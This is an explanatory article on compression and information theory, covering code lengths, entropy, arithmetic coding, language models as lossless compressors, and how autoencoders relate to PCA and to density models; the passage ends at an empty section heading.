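# Autoencoders and Embeddings as Compression, and Their Relation to Density Models

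## Codes, probabilities, autoencoders and embeddings

An autoencoder is a neural network (a function whose many adjustable numbers are set by training on examples) that learns to copy its input to its output through a narrow middle stage. To get the input through that stage, the network has to find a compact description of it. A density model is a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible piece of data. For example, it might assign a fairly high probability to an ordinary English sentence and a tiny one to a string of random letters. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, connects the two by showing that any assignment of probabilities to data defines a way of compressing the data, and vice versa.

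Embeddings are lists of numbers that search engines and language models use to represent words, documents or images. They also resemble compressed data, though how closely depends on how they were trained.

### Codes and code lengths

A code assigns each possible message a string of binary digits, called its codeword. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gives the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with the probabilities below.

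| Letter | Probability | Surprisal | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 bits | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 bits | 111 |

Shannon's code uses an average of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 digits per letter. This is less than the two digits per letter of a fixed-length code, because the most common letter has the shortest codeword.

A code is uniquely decodable when no two different sequences of messages produce the same string of digits. TU Berlin's *Prefix Codes and Kraft's Inequality* describes this as the minimum requirement for a useful code. The code A = 0, B = 1, C = 01 is not uniquely decodable, since 01 could mean C or AB. Shannon's code is, because no codeword is the beginning of another. A receiver who reads 011010 can split it at once into 0, 110 and 10, which is ACB.

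Lossless compression, such as ZIP, allows the original data to be recovered exactly. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, allows only an approximation to be recovered, because different originals can be compressed to the same string. Rate-distortion theory studies the minimum number of bits needed for a given amount of error.

The third column of the table gives the surprisal of each letter, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, −log p(x). Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, a word that Shannon credits to the statistician J. W. Tukey. Natural logarithms, which most machine-learning software uses, give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An event of probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits because 2³ = 8, and a certain event has a surprisal of zero.

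In the table, each codeword is exactly as long as its letter's surprisal only because the probabilities are all powers of one half. A letter of probability 0.3 has a surprisal of 1.74 bits, but a codeword must have a whole number of digits. The gap matters little in practice, because a sender can code many letters together as one block, usually with arithmetic coding, and bring the number of bits per letter very close to the surprisal. *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (Hinton and Zemel, 1993) therefore treats −log p(x) as the true code length of x, and most later work does the same.

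### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average surprisal of a source, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). It is 1.75 bits for the four letters above and 1 bit for a fair coin, but only 0.081 bits for a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, because the outcome is so predictable. Shannon proved that no lossless code has an average length below the entropy, and that codes for long blocks can get arbitrarily close to it. He also estimated that ordinary English is about 50 percent redundant, counting only regularities that span up to about eight letters. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and see whether a reader could restore them.

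To reach that floor a designer needs the true probabilities, and for text or photographs nobody has them. What people have is a model, q, fitted to examples. Cross-entropy is the average code length when the data come from p and the code comes from q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Suppose a designer reverses the codewords, giving D 0, C 10, B 110 and A 111. The average rises to 2.625 bits per letter, which is worse than the 2 bits needed without any statistics. The excess over the entropy, here 0.875 bits, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the source. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The mismatch can be large in practice. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used a small network trained only on Wikipedia text to code patches of photographs, and the coded patches were 194 percent of their original size.

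Cross-entropy is also what language models are trained to minimise. Statisticians would call this maximum likelihood, where the likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed data. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, explain that the entropy of the data does not depend on the model, so lowering the cross-entropy is the same as lowering the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They also warn that a flexible model can maximise the likelihood of a finite training set by putting all its probability on the training examples. The resulting code would work well for the training set but be useless for new messages, so cross-entropy is meaningful only when measured on data that the model has not seen.

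Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one variable saves, on average, in describing another. Shannon's example is a noisy telegraph line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and gets one digit in a hundred wrong. It is tempting to say that 990 bits a second get through. But the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and finding out would take further information. The temptation leads to nonsense on a line so noisy that its output has nothing to do with its input: half the digits would still be right by luck, and the sum would credit the line with 500 bits a second when the receiver could have tossed a coin instead. The right quantity is

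I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the digit sent that remains once the digit received is known. On Shannon's line that is 0.081 bits per digit, so 919 bits a second get through. On the hopeless line it is a full bit, and nothing does. The formula gives the same answer with X and Y exchanged, and it applies just as well when X is a photograph and Y is the list of numbers that a network computes from it.

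### Probability and probability density

Letters are discrete, but a length or a voltage can take any value in a range, so each exact value usually has probability zero. For such data, a model gives a density, which is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume when the data have several components.

Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1 and depends on the unit of measurement, so it gives a code length only once someone decides how finely to record the value. Suppose that a length is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1 metres. Its density there is 10 per metre, and minus the base-2 logarithm of 10 is −3.3, which cannot be a number of bits. In centimetres, the density is 0.1 and minus its logarithm is +3.3. If the length is recorded to the millimetre, each possible reading has probability 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 and takes 6.6 bits, whichever unit the density was in.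 Each halving of the step size adds one bit.

In the October 1948 instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon approaches continuous signals by dividing the range into small regions and letting them shrink. As the regions shrink, the code length needed to state a value grows without limit, but the difference between two models' code lengths converges if both use the same region size. This is why people can compare densities, provided that the units match.

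Hinton and Zemel write the step into the cost. To send a number x to within a small width t, using a bell-shaped (Gaussian) density with mean zero and standard deviation σ, costs

−log t + ½ log(2πσ²) + x²/(2σ²)

in nats. Only the last term depends on x, and it grows with the square of x. If x is the error in a copy, then squared error, the commonest measure of how badly a network has reproduced its input, is a code length in disguise: it is the price of sending the correction, up to a constant and a scale that σ sets.

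### Autoencoders, latent variables and embeddings

An encoder maps a piece of data x to a representation z, and a decoder maps z back to an approximation of x. An autoencoder joins the two at a bottleneck, which in the simplest case means that z has fewer numbers than x. It is trained to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the squared distance between the input and the copy. Duarte and colleagues note that with a wide enough bottleneck and flexible enough networks, the autoencoder could become the identity function, which copies the input perfectly without compressing it.

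Cottrell, Munro and Zipser (1987), in *Learning Internal Representation From Gray-Scale Images*, built an early autoencoder. Their network took the 64 brightness values of an 8 × 8 patch of a photograph and passed them through 16 middle units to 64 outputs. They trained it on about 150,000 patches drawn at random from a single picture of a research group. They then rounded each middle unit's value to one of 32 levels, which takes 5 bits. Each patch therefore took up 80 bits, or 1.25 bits per pixel, compared with 8 bits per pixel in the original. The mean squared error was 0.47 percent of the picture's mean squared intensity, and the most noticeable loss was the stripes on one man's shirt. The stripes reappeared when they used 32 middle units at 4 bits each, or 2 bits per pixel.

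Autoencoder researchers often call z "the code", but it is not yet a code in Shannon's sense. Sixteen real numbers become a string of 80 digits only after rounding, and Cottrell and colleagues had to choose how to round them before they could compare their network with other image compression methods.

A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain or generate the data. Hinton and Zemel made a set of small images, 96 pixels each, by drawing a smooth curve through five points at random heights and blurring it. The pixels are the data, and the five heights are latent variables because they determine the picture but the network never receives them. A latent variable model generates data x from latent variables z, as a decoder does, and needs a probability distribution over z. An ordinary autoencoder can turn a given picture into a z and back, but it has no distribution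 over z, so by itself it assigns no probability to the picture.

An embedding is a vector that a trained encoder assigns to an input, for use in place of the input. A search engine, for instance, can use the distance between two documents' vectors to estimate whether they are about the same thing. The representation inside an autoencoder can serve as an embedding, but many encoders are trained without a decoder, on tasks other than reconstructing the input, such as naming the object in a picture or predicting which words occur near a given word. These encoders can discard any information that does not help with their task.

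Duarte and colleagues place representations on a spectrum. At one end is lossless compression, which keeps everything needed to answer any question about the data. At the other is a single number that is ideal for one purpose. For readings from a particle detector, the ratio of their probability under "electron" to their probability under "proton" is enough to decide between those two particles, but it may be no help in identifying a third. An autoencoder falls between these extremes, and it is trained to keep the details that most reduce its reconstruction error, whether or not they are useful for a later task. The shirt stripes were a small part of the squared error, but a system that sorts shirts would need them, even though one that counts the people in the picture would not. Duarte and colleagues note that an autoencoder's representation is not guaranteed to be optimal for another task.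 They list the move from pre-trained autoencoders to training a whole network directly on its final task as one of the trends that marked the start of deep learning.

### From Shannon to the description length of an autoencoder

Shannon (1948) derived the shortest code from known probabilities. Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978) instead used code length to choose a model. The number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model one assumes, so one should choose the model that gives the shortest description. This became the minimum description length principle. Rissanen used two-part codes, which the encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle* presents as a general way to code nearly as well as the best model in a given class without knowing beforehand which model that is. Work on compression with neural networks began separately.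 Cottrell and colleagues credit Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) with the first learning algorithm that could make a network squeeze its input through a narrow channel. In 1987, the year of Cottrell and colleagues' own image experiments, Ballard described networks that rebuild their input from an internal representation and learn from the mismatch. Hinton and Zemel joined the two lines of work in 1993. They imagined a sender who transmits z and then the correction that turns the decoder's approximation into the exact input, so that a lossy copy becomes part of a lossless message. The total length is the bits for z, the bits for the correction and, counted once, the bits for the decoder, which they ignored on the assumption of plentiful data. On the pictures of curves, a network that described each image by several choices at once needed about 7 bits for z and 18 for the correction, while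 one that picked a single unit out of 24 needed only 4 bits for z but 36 for the correction. Variational autoencoders today are trained on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is a version of this total with the sign reversed.

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) take the idea further in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, where they offer compression as a universal principle for learning both the distribution of data and a good representation of it. Shannon's work gives some reason for caution. He wrote that messages often have meaning, but that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", so a code length counts digits regardless of what they mean. People want representations for tasks such as recognising the man in the shirt or finding the document, and even if a model is a code, a better code may not be a better representation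 for those tasks.

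## How a probability model becomes a lossless code

A binary code can give some messages short codewords only by giving others long ones. The Kraft inequality states the limit. If L(x) is the number of digits in the codeword for message x, then every uniquely decodable code satisfies

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all possible messages. The converse holds too: for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code, meaning one in which no codeword is the beginning of another, with exactly those lengths.

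For prefix codes, we can see why by treating each codeword as an interval between 0 and 1. Putting "0." in front of a codeword turns it into a binary fraction, so 10 becomes 0.10, or one half. The fractions that start with those digits fill the interval from 1/2 up to 3/4, which has width 2^(−2). Similarly, a codeword of L digits takes up an interval of width 2^(−L). Two of these intervals overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other, so in a prefix code they do not overlap, and their widths add up to at most 1. To build a code from a list of lengths that meet this limit, we sort the lengths from shortest to longest and lay the intervals end to end from 0. Each interval then begins at a multiple of its own width, so its starting point can be written with L binary digits after the point, and those digits are the codeword.

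Shannon's codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have widths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1 and so fill the line. The widths of the ambiguous code 0, 1 and 01 add up to 1.25, so any binary code with those three lengths is ambiguous.

### Codes from models and models from codes

A model q gives each message x a probability q(x), and these probabilities add up to 1. Rounding −log₂ q(x) up to a whole number gives a code length L(x) for each message. Since 2^(−L(x)) is at most q(x), the values of 2^(−L(x)) add up to at most 1, so a prefix code with those lengths exists. Rounding adds less than one bit per message, so if q is the true distribution, the average length lies between the entropy and the entropy plus one bit. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives the same range for the best possible prefix code.

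Now start from a code with lengths L(x), and define

q(x) = 2^(−L(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum in the Kraft inequality. This q is a model, and it gives high probability to the messages with short codewords. If Z is 1, the code is ideal for that model. If Z is less than 1, some strings of digits go unused, and apart from rounding, every message could be shorter by −log₂ Z bits. Anyone who picks a code has therefore picked a model, whether or not they think of it that way. For example, a code that spends two digits on each of four letters is the right one only if all four are equally likely.

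The extra bits that a wrong model costs are the cross-entropy minus the entropy:

Σ p(x) [−log₂ q(x)] − Σ p(x) [−log₂ p(x)] = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. This follows because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every t > 0, so Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) = 0.

Suppose a source emits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, independently each time. A has a surprisal of 0.322 bits and B has 2.322, so the entropy is 0.722 bits per symbol. A code based on a uniform model uses 1 bit per symbol, 0.278 more than the entropy. If a model gives a symbol zero probability and that symbol then occurs, the code has no codeword for it. Compressor designers prevent this by giving every possible symbol at least a small probability.

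### Arithmetic coding by hand

A sender who codes this source one symbol at a time needs at least one digit per symbol, so knowing that A is common doesn't help. Arithmetic coding avoids this by giving the whole message a single codeword. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities, with A's share first. The sender keeps the first symbol's share, divides it in the same proportions, and continues through the message. The steps for the message AAB are shown below, where [a, b) means the interval that includes a but not b.

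| Symbol | Part for A | Part for B | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0, 0.8) | [0.8, 1) | [0, 0.8) |
| A | [0, 0.64) | [0.64, 0.8) | [0, 0.64) |
| B | [0, 0.512) | [0.512, 0.64) | [0.512, 0.64) |

The final interval, [0.512, 0.64), has width 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, which is the probability of the message, and −log₂ 0.128 is 2.97 bits. The sender looks for the shortest string of binary digits whose own interval fits inside this one. No three-digit string fits, because 100 covers [0.5, 0.625), which starts too low, and 101 covers [0.625, 0.75), which ends too high. The code is the four-digit string 1001, which covers [0.5625, 0.625).

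The receiver reads 1001 as 0.5625 and repeats the divisions. That number is below 0.8, so the first symbol is A. It is below 0.64, so the second is A. It is above 0.512, so the third is B. The receiver also has to know when to stop, either from a stated length or from a symbol that marks the end.

A uniform model would have coded AAB in three digits, so here the better model does slightly worse. AAB has more Bs than the source usually produces, and the search for a string that fits can add up to two digits, though only once per message. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the general bound that the expected length of an arithmetic code is at most 2 bits above the cross-entropy of the whole sequence. For a thousand symbols from this source, that means about 722 to 724 bits, compared with 1,000 under the uniform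 model.

The choice of number within the interval matters for short messages because it affects the length of the code. Wang and Fritz (2024), in *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors*, encode AAAB with the same probabilities. For simplicity, they take the midpoint of the final interval, [0.4096, 0.512), and write it in eight binary digits, although the four digits 0111 would have been enough.

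The proportions can change at each step. A language model gives a new set of probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) based on all the tokens before it. The width of the final interval is the product of the conditional probabilities of the tokens in the text, which is the probability the model gives to the whole text. Any model that predicts one symbol at a time can therefore be used directly for arithmetic coding. Models with latent variables usually cannot, and need a different scheme called bits-back coding.

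### Compressors as generative models

The Kraft inequality can also turn an ordinary compressor into a model that generates data. Delétang and colleagues did this with the compression program gzip. To find the probability of the next byte, they compressed the data so far, then compressed it again with each possible byte added. If a byte added n bits to the compressed length, they gave it a probability of 2^−n. They then gave gzip the left half of each row of a photograph and drew the right half from these probabilities, one pixel at a time. They did the same with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's was much noisier.

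One reason is that gzip saves space by finding long repeated strings, and a test that adds a single byte can miss these repeats. Also, gzip's output is a whole number of bytes, so an extra input byte often adds either nothing or 8 bits to the output, and the probabilities jump by factors of 256. Delétang and colleagues add that, in theory, a good compression rate does not guarantee good samples, since small errors accumulate as the model continues from its own output.

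The same reasoning explains what a compressor loses when it uses only the order in which a language model ranks the possible next tokens. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple code of this kind in a study of fast decompression, *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*. The correct token takes 2 bits if it was the model's first choice, 4 if it was second to fourth, 7 if it was fifth to thirty-second, and 20 otherwise. Those lengths correspond to probabilities of 1/4, 1/16, 1/128 and about one in a million. With a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens, the Kraft sum is about 0.80, so about a fifth of the code space is unused. The larger loss arises because the code uses 2 bits for the first choice whether the model gave it a probability of 99 percent or 20 percent. With the same model, this code needed 0.4 to 0.8 more bits per byte of text than arithmetic coding,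 and decoding was only 10 to 20 percent faster.

### From a density to a code length

A density p(x) gives a code length only for a chosen step size, or bin width, d. If the density is roughly level across a bin, the probability of the bin is p(x)d, and the code length is

−log₂(p(x)d) = −log₂ p(x) − log₂ d

Changing the unit of measurement scales the density p(x) and the bin width d by inverse factors, so the number of bits stays the same. For data with n components, the bin has volume dⁿ, so a mistake in units makes the error in the number of bits n times as large.

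Brightness values in photographs are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each bin has width 1. Many programs divide the values by 256 before training, which multiplies the density by 256 for each pixel and lowers −log₂ p(x) by 8 bits per pixel. For example, −5 bits per pixel on the new scale corresponds to 3 bits per pixel on the old one.

The formula fails when the density changes a lot within one bin. Suppose a model predicts a pixel with a Gaussian density centred on the correct value. If the standard deviation is 2 brightness levels, the density at the centre is 0.199 and the formula gives 2.33 bits. The exact figure, calculated from the area under the curve across the bin, is 2.34 bits. If the standard deviation is 0.1 levels, the density is 3.99 and the formula gives −2 bits, which no code can achieve. Almost all of the area now lies inside the bin, so the exact figure is close to zero.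 A model's density can rise without limit as its peaks narrow around the whole numbers, but the probability of a bin never exceeds 1.

For recorded sound, choosing the bin size means choosing the bit depth, the number of bits kept for each sample of the sound wave. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) trained a single network to compress commercial music at three depths. It shrank the recordings by a factor of 3.4 at 8 bits, 1.78 at 16 bits and 1.49 at 24 bits, or to about 2.4, 9.0 and 16.1 bits per sample. If the extra bits had been pure noise, each step up in depth would have added 8 bits per sample to the compressed size. The steps added 6.6 and 7.1, so the network could predict very little of the finer detail. Long and colleagues suggest that much of the finest detail in 24-bit sound is inaudible noise, but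 a lossless code still has to store it.

### Language models as compressors

Researchers were already combining neural networks with arithmetic coding in the 1990s. In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tried this with language models that others had trained, and included kinds of data the models weren't designed for. Their three datasets, each one gigabyte, were Wikipedia text (enwik9), greyscale patches from photographs, and recorded speech. Because the models could process only short stretches at a time, the researchers split the data into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each separately.

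Chinchilla 70B compressed the Wikipedia text to 8.3 percent of its original size and Meta's Llama 2 7B compressed it to 8.9 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for gzip, which could use the whole file. More surprisingly, Chinchilla 70B also beat PNG, a format made for images, and FLAC, a format made for sound. PNG reduced image patches to 58.5 percent and FLAC reduced speech to 30.3 percent. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla 70B 43.4 percent on image patches and 16.4 percent on speech, while its table of results gives 48.0 and 21.0 percent. Delétang and colleagues attribute these results to learning within each piece of data, since the weights stayed fixed and compression improved as the model processed more of the piece. On random data, which no method can compress on average, the output was slightly larger than the input.

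They also found that splitting text into longer tokens did not reliably improve compression. Switching from single characters to a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens reduced the compressed size from 22.9 to 19.3 percent of the original for a network with 200,000 parameters, but increased it from 6.4 to 9.0 percent for one with 38 million. Although tokenization loses no information and so in principle should make no difference, longer tokens fit more text into the model's limited context and make each prediction harder.

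The speech result has not held up at higher audio quality. Delétang and colleagues used 8-bit sound. Long and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 2 7B on 16-bit recordings from the same collection, and Llama 2 compressed them by a factor of 1.64, compared with 1.74 for FLAC. Llama 2 also compressed less than FLAC on all the other 16-bit and 24-bit collections. Networks that Long and colleagues trained on sound compressed 16-bit audio better than FLAC by an average of 18 percent, but they compressed 24-bit music by a factor of only 1.48, compared with 1.63 for FLAC. The claim that a text model is a general-purpose compressor is therefore much weaker for sound in the formats people use to store it.

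Recent work on text has mostly reduced the computation the method needs or fitted it better to particular material. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, combined a language model of only 135 million parameters with several simple predictors that learn as they process the file, and compressed enwik8, the first 100 megabytes of enwik9, to 11.74 percent of its original size. *LLM-based Source Code Compression via Thresholded Symbol Ranking* (2026) reports larger gains for program code than for ordinary prose. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, halved the compressed size of text written by language models by adding a small set of extra weights trained on text of the same type. In each case, compression improves because the model is closer to the source, as the Kullback-Leibler formula predicts.

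These compressors are still slow. Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, used a half-billion-parameter model to compress data to about 14 percent of its original size at 181 kilobytes a second, so a gigabyte would take about an hour and a half. In their starting version, the arithmetic coder, not the network, took 97 percent of the time because it processed the probabilities of the entire vocabulary at every step, although a sender needs only the interval of the token that came next. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues calculated when such methods would pay for themselves. According to Yan and colleagues' summary of the result, the savings on storage take years to cover the cost of the computing.

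Decompression is harder to speed up, because the receiver must decode all the earlier tokens before it can predict the next one. Yan and colleagues tried predicting six tokens at once from the same preceding text. This ignores what the first of the six reveals about the others, so even a perfect predictor would need extra bits equal to the mutual information between the six tokens, given the earlier text. In their tests the output was two to three times as large, though imperfect predictions caused part of the increase.

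### Identical probabilities at both ends

Arithmetic decoding works only if the receiver divides the interval in exactly the same places as the sender. If one boundary moves and the coded number falls on the wrong side of it, the receiver decodes the wrong token. That token becomes part of the context for every later prediction, and the rest of the message is lost. According to Adams and colleagues, the sender and receiver must use the same model, tokenizer, set of allowed tokens, context handling and coder settings.

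Even with all of these the same, two computers can calculate different probabilities because they round, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Yan and colleagues give an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where 2049 rounds to 2048, so (2048 + 1) − 2048 is 0 but 2048 + (1 − 2048) is 1. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order in which a graphics processor adds them depends partly on how many tokens it is processing at once. A sender who has the entire text can process many tokens together, whereas a receiver has to process them one at a time, so their probabilities can differ in the last digits even on the same machine. Yan and colleagues fixed this by rewriting the affected operations so that the order never changes. When they used two language models together, some files still failed to decode in 16-bit arithmetic, and they did not find out why.

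Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, measured the problem across two Apple laptops with different chips. They compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short extracts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one laptop and tried to decompress them on the other, using the same Llama 3.1 model. With plain arithmetic coding, none of the files decompressed correctly.

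Their remedy is to round the probabilities coarsely enough that the sender and receiver agree. They write each token as a string of binary digits, and for each digit both sides replace the model's probability with the middle of a wide bin. Each digit also has a "helper" digit, which signals the receiver to use the edge of the bin instead when the sender's probability is so close to it that the receiver's might fall on the other side. The setting that recovered every file has only four bins, so a digit that the model predicts with certainty gets a probability of 0.875. With 17 digits per token, plus their helpers, a completely predictable token takes about 5 bits instead of almost none. On a 10-megabyte sample of Wikipedia, the compressed size rose from 7.8 to 24.9 percent of the original.

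Adler and Tang note that this still beats conventional compressors, the best of which reached 35.2 percent in their test. But one of those compressors, cmix, reached 35.6 percent in that test and compresses the full enwik8 file to 14.6 percent, according to Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*. It is therefore doubtful that the method would beat cmix on long files.

### Paying for the model

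A receiver who does not have Llama 2 can do nothing with a file that Llama 2 compressed. One way to account for this is a two-part code, which sends the model first and then the data coded with it. The sender chooses the parameters θ that minimise the total

L(θ) − log₂ q_θ(data)

where L(θ) is the number of bits needed to write the parameters down. Delétang and colleagues charged 2 bytes for each parameter. Llama 2's 7 billion parameters then take up 14 gigabytes, and the total for one gigabyte of Wikipedia is 1,408.9 percent of the original size. LZMA2, the method in the 7-Zip program, needs 23.0 percent. If both rates held for longer texts, Llama 2 would start to come out ahead at about 100 gigabytes.

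Including the model's size in the compressed size changes the ranking completely. The table includes a small network from *L3TC* (2024), which aims to compress text with little computation, and NNCP, a program that grew out of Bellard's *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (2019).

| Compressor | Output, % of enwik9 | With model or program, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 | Mahoney |
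| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 23.0 | Delétang and colleagues |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 | Delétang and colleagues |
| L3TC, 12 million parameters | 16.0 | 18.4 | *L3TC* |
| NNCP 3.2 | 10.7 | 10.7 | Mahoney |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 1,408.9 | Delétang and colleagues |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 14,008.3 | Delétang and colleagues |

The number of bits needed to send a network depends heavily on how the sender encodes it. Parameters are continuous, so the sender has to choose a bin width, as with any density. Adler and Tang ran Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, at 4 bits per parameter, a quarter of what Delétang and colleagues would have counted, and still compressed Wikipedia text to 7.8 percent. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026)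 describes two-part codes as generally suboptimal for this kind of task. The figure of 1,408.9 percent therefore reflects one way of sending Llama 2, and the shortest description of the network could be much smaller.

Prequential codes, also called online codes, avoid sending the parameters at all. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender codes the first piece of data with it, the receiver decodes that piece, and both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. They then use the improved model for the next piece, and so on. The total is

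Σ −log₂ q_i(x_i)

where q_i is the model after training on everything before x_i. The only overhead is the program that does the training.

Suppose the sender and receiver don't know the symbol probabilities, and both estimate them with Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of each symbol so far. In the message AAB, the first A gets probability 1/2, the second gets 2/3 and the B gets 1/4. The product is 1/12, so the message takes 3.58 bits, compared with 2.97 if they had known from the start that the probabilities were 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. For a thousand symbols of which 800 are A, the total is 726.9 bits, compared with 721.9, so learning the probabilities adds 5 bits.

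A good two-part code needs about the same number of bits here. A thousand symbols determine the proportion of As only to within about a percent, so sending it more precisely would waste bits. For simple models that fit the source, *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* gives an overhead of about ½ log₂ N bits per parameter for N observations, which is also 5 bits in this example. It adds that this rule is not guaranteed to hold for neural networks.

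For large networks, the two methods can give very different code lengths. A two-part code uses bits to encode every parameter, whether or not it helps with the data. With a prequential code, the only added length comes from the network's poor predictions while it is learning, so a huge network that learns quickly adds little. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends prequential codes for studying how networks adapt to new data because the number of parameters is a poor guide to a network's effective complexity. Delétang and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier that prequential codes compress better with networks that have more parameters than they need.

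NNCP implements a prequential code. It trains its network on the file as it compresses, and the decompressor repeats the training. NNCP led Mahoney's ranking in March 2026 with a total of 107,261,318 bytes for the billion bytes of enwik9. Totals in the ranking include the zipped decompressor, which for NNCP is less than 630,000 bytes. Compression took about 67 hours, and decompression took almost as long.

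Prequential codes also provide an estimate of how much information a trained network has learned about the data. A plot of the bits used to encode each successive example starts high and levels off as the network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) takes the area between this curve and its final level as the description length of the trained model. In the example with a thousand symbols, that area is roughly the 5 bits spent on learning. The estimate depends on the training method as well as the network, because a method that needs more examples to reach the same final level has a larger area under its curve. For neural networks the estimate is also approximate, because researchers usually retrain after each block of examples to avoid the time needed to retrain after every one.

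*Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) argues that if the sender and receiver agree on the model beforehand, its complexity "should not be counted toward the compression rate" in Shannon's formulation. That is reasonable for a model that many people use for many files. Yan and colleagues calculate that 1.4 gigabytes of extra weights would add 0.11 bits per byte to a 100-gigabyte archive, and only 0.011 to a one-terabyte archive. But the model must be fixed without using the file to be compressed. Otherwise a sender could put enwik9 itself into the "model" and transmit it with a single digit. Yan and colleagues kept their test files out of the training data for their extra weights. Delétang and colleagues had no such control over Chinchilla's training data, which included Wikipedia, so its compression rate of 8.3 percent may partly reflect training on the same text.

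## What a bottleneck compresses: dimensions, bits and distortion

The simplest autoencoder is linear. Its encoder multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to get a shorter list of numbers z, and its decoder multiplies z by another matrix W₂ to get the copy. Training it on squared error gives a result closely related to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for reducing the dimensions of data. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. It keeps only the leading directions.

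To see the connection, assume that the data average to zero and that z has k numbers. Every copy then lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, which is a line if k is 1 and a plane if k is 2. The best copy of x in a given subspace is the point nearest to x, and by Pythagoras' theorem

|x|² = |copy|² + |x − copy|²

The average of the left side is the total variance of the data, which training cannot change. So the subspace with the smallest error is the one in which the copies vary most, which is the subspace PCA keeps. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) gets the same result from the Eckart-Young theorem of 1936, which gives the best lower-rank approximation to a matrix.

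A linear autoencoder learns the subspace but not the separate directions within it. If the encoder mixes the numbers in z in any reversible way and the decoder undoes the mixing, the copies and the error stay the same, so one number in z may be a blend of several principal components. Extra terms in the training loss can remove this freedom. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025), penalizing the squared weights by a different amount for each unit makes the network recover the principal components separately and in order.

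Suppose the data are points on a page whose horizontal and vertical positions are independent, with variances of 4 and 1. A linear autoencoder with one middle unit keeps the horizontal position and replaces every vertical position with the average. Its mean squared error is 1, out of a total variance of 5.

### What nonlinearity adds

A nonlinear autoencoder can compress points on a curve into fewer numbers than PCA needs. If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, their variance is ½ in every direction, so projecting them onto any straight line through the centre loses half the total variance, and PCA needs two numbers per point to avoid that loss. A nonlinear encoder can output only the angle, and the decoder can turn it back into a position with no error.

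Nonlinear units can also learn relationships that don't appear in variances and correlations. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial data with two hidden directions in heavy noise. PCA could find the first direction because it had extra variance. The second had the same variance as the noise, but its signal depended on the signal in the first. For example, the second signal might tend to be large whenever the first was far from zero, whether positive or negative, which leaves the two uncorrelated. The paper shows that an autoencoder with a single nonlinear unit could align with both directions, given a suitable nonlinear function. The common function tanh failed for the kind of dependence in this example but worked when the relationship involved the cube of the first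 signal.

In that study, the network with the nonlinear unit captured more of the hidden structure than the linear network but had a higher reconstruction error. Its reconstructions still had to lie on a straight line, and PCA already gives the line with the smallest squared error.

### Why fewer dimensions do not mean fewer bits

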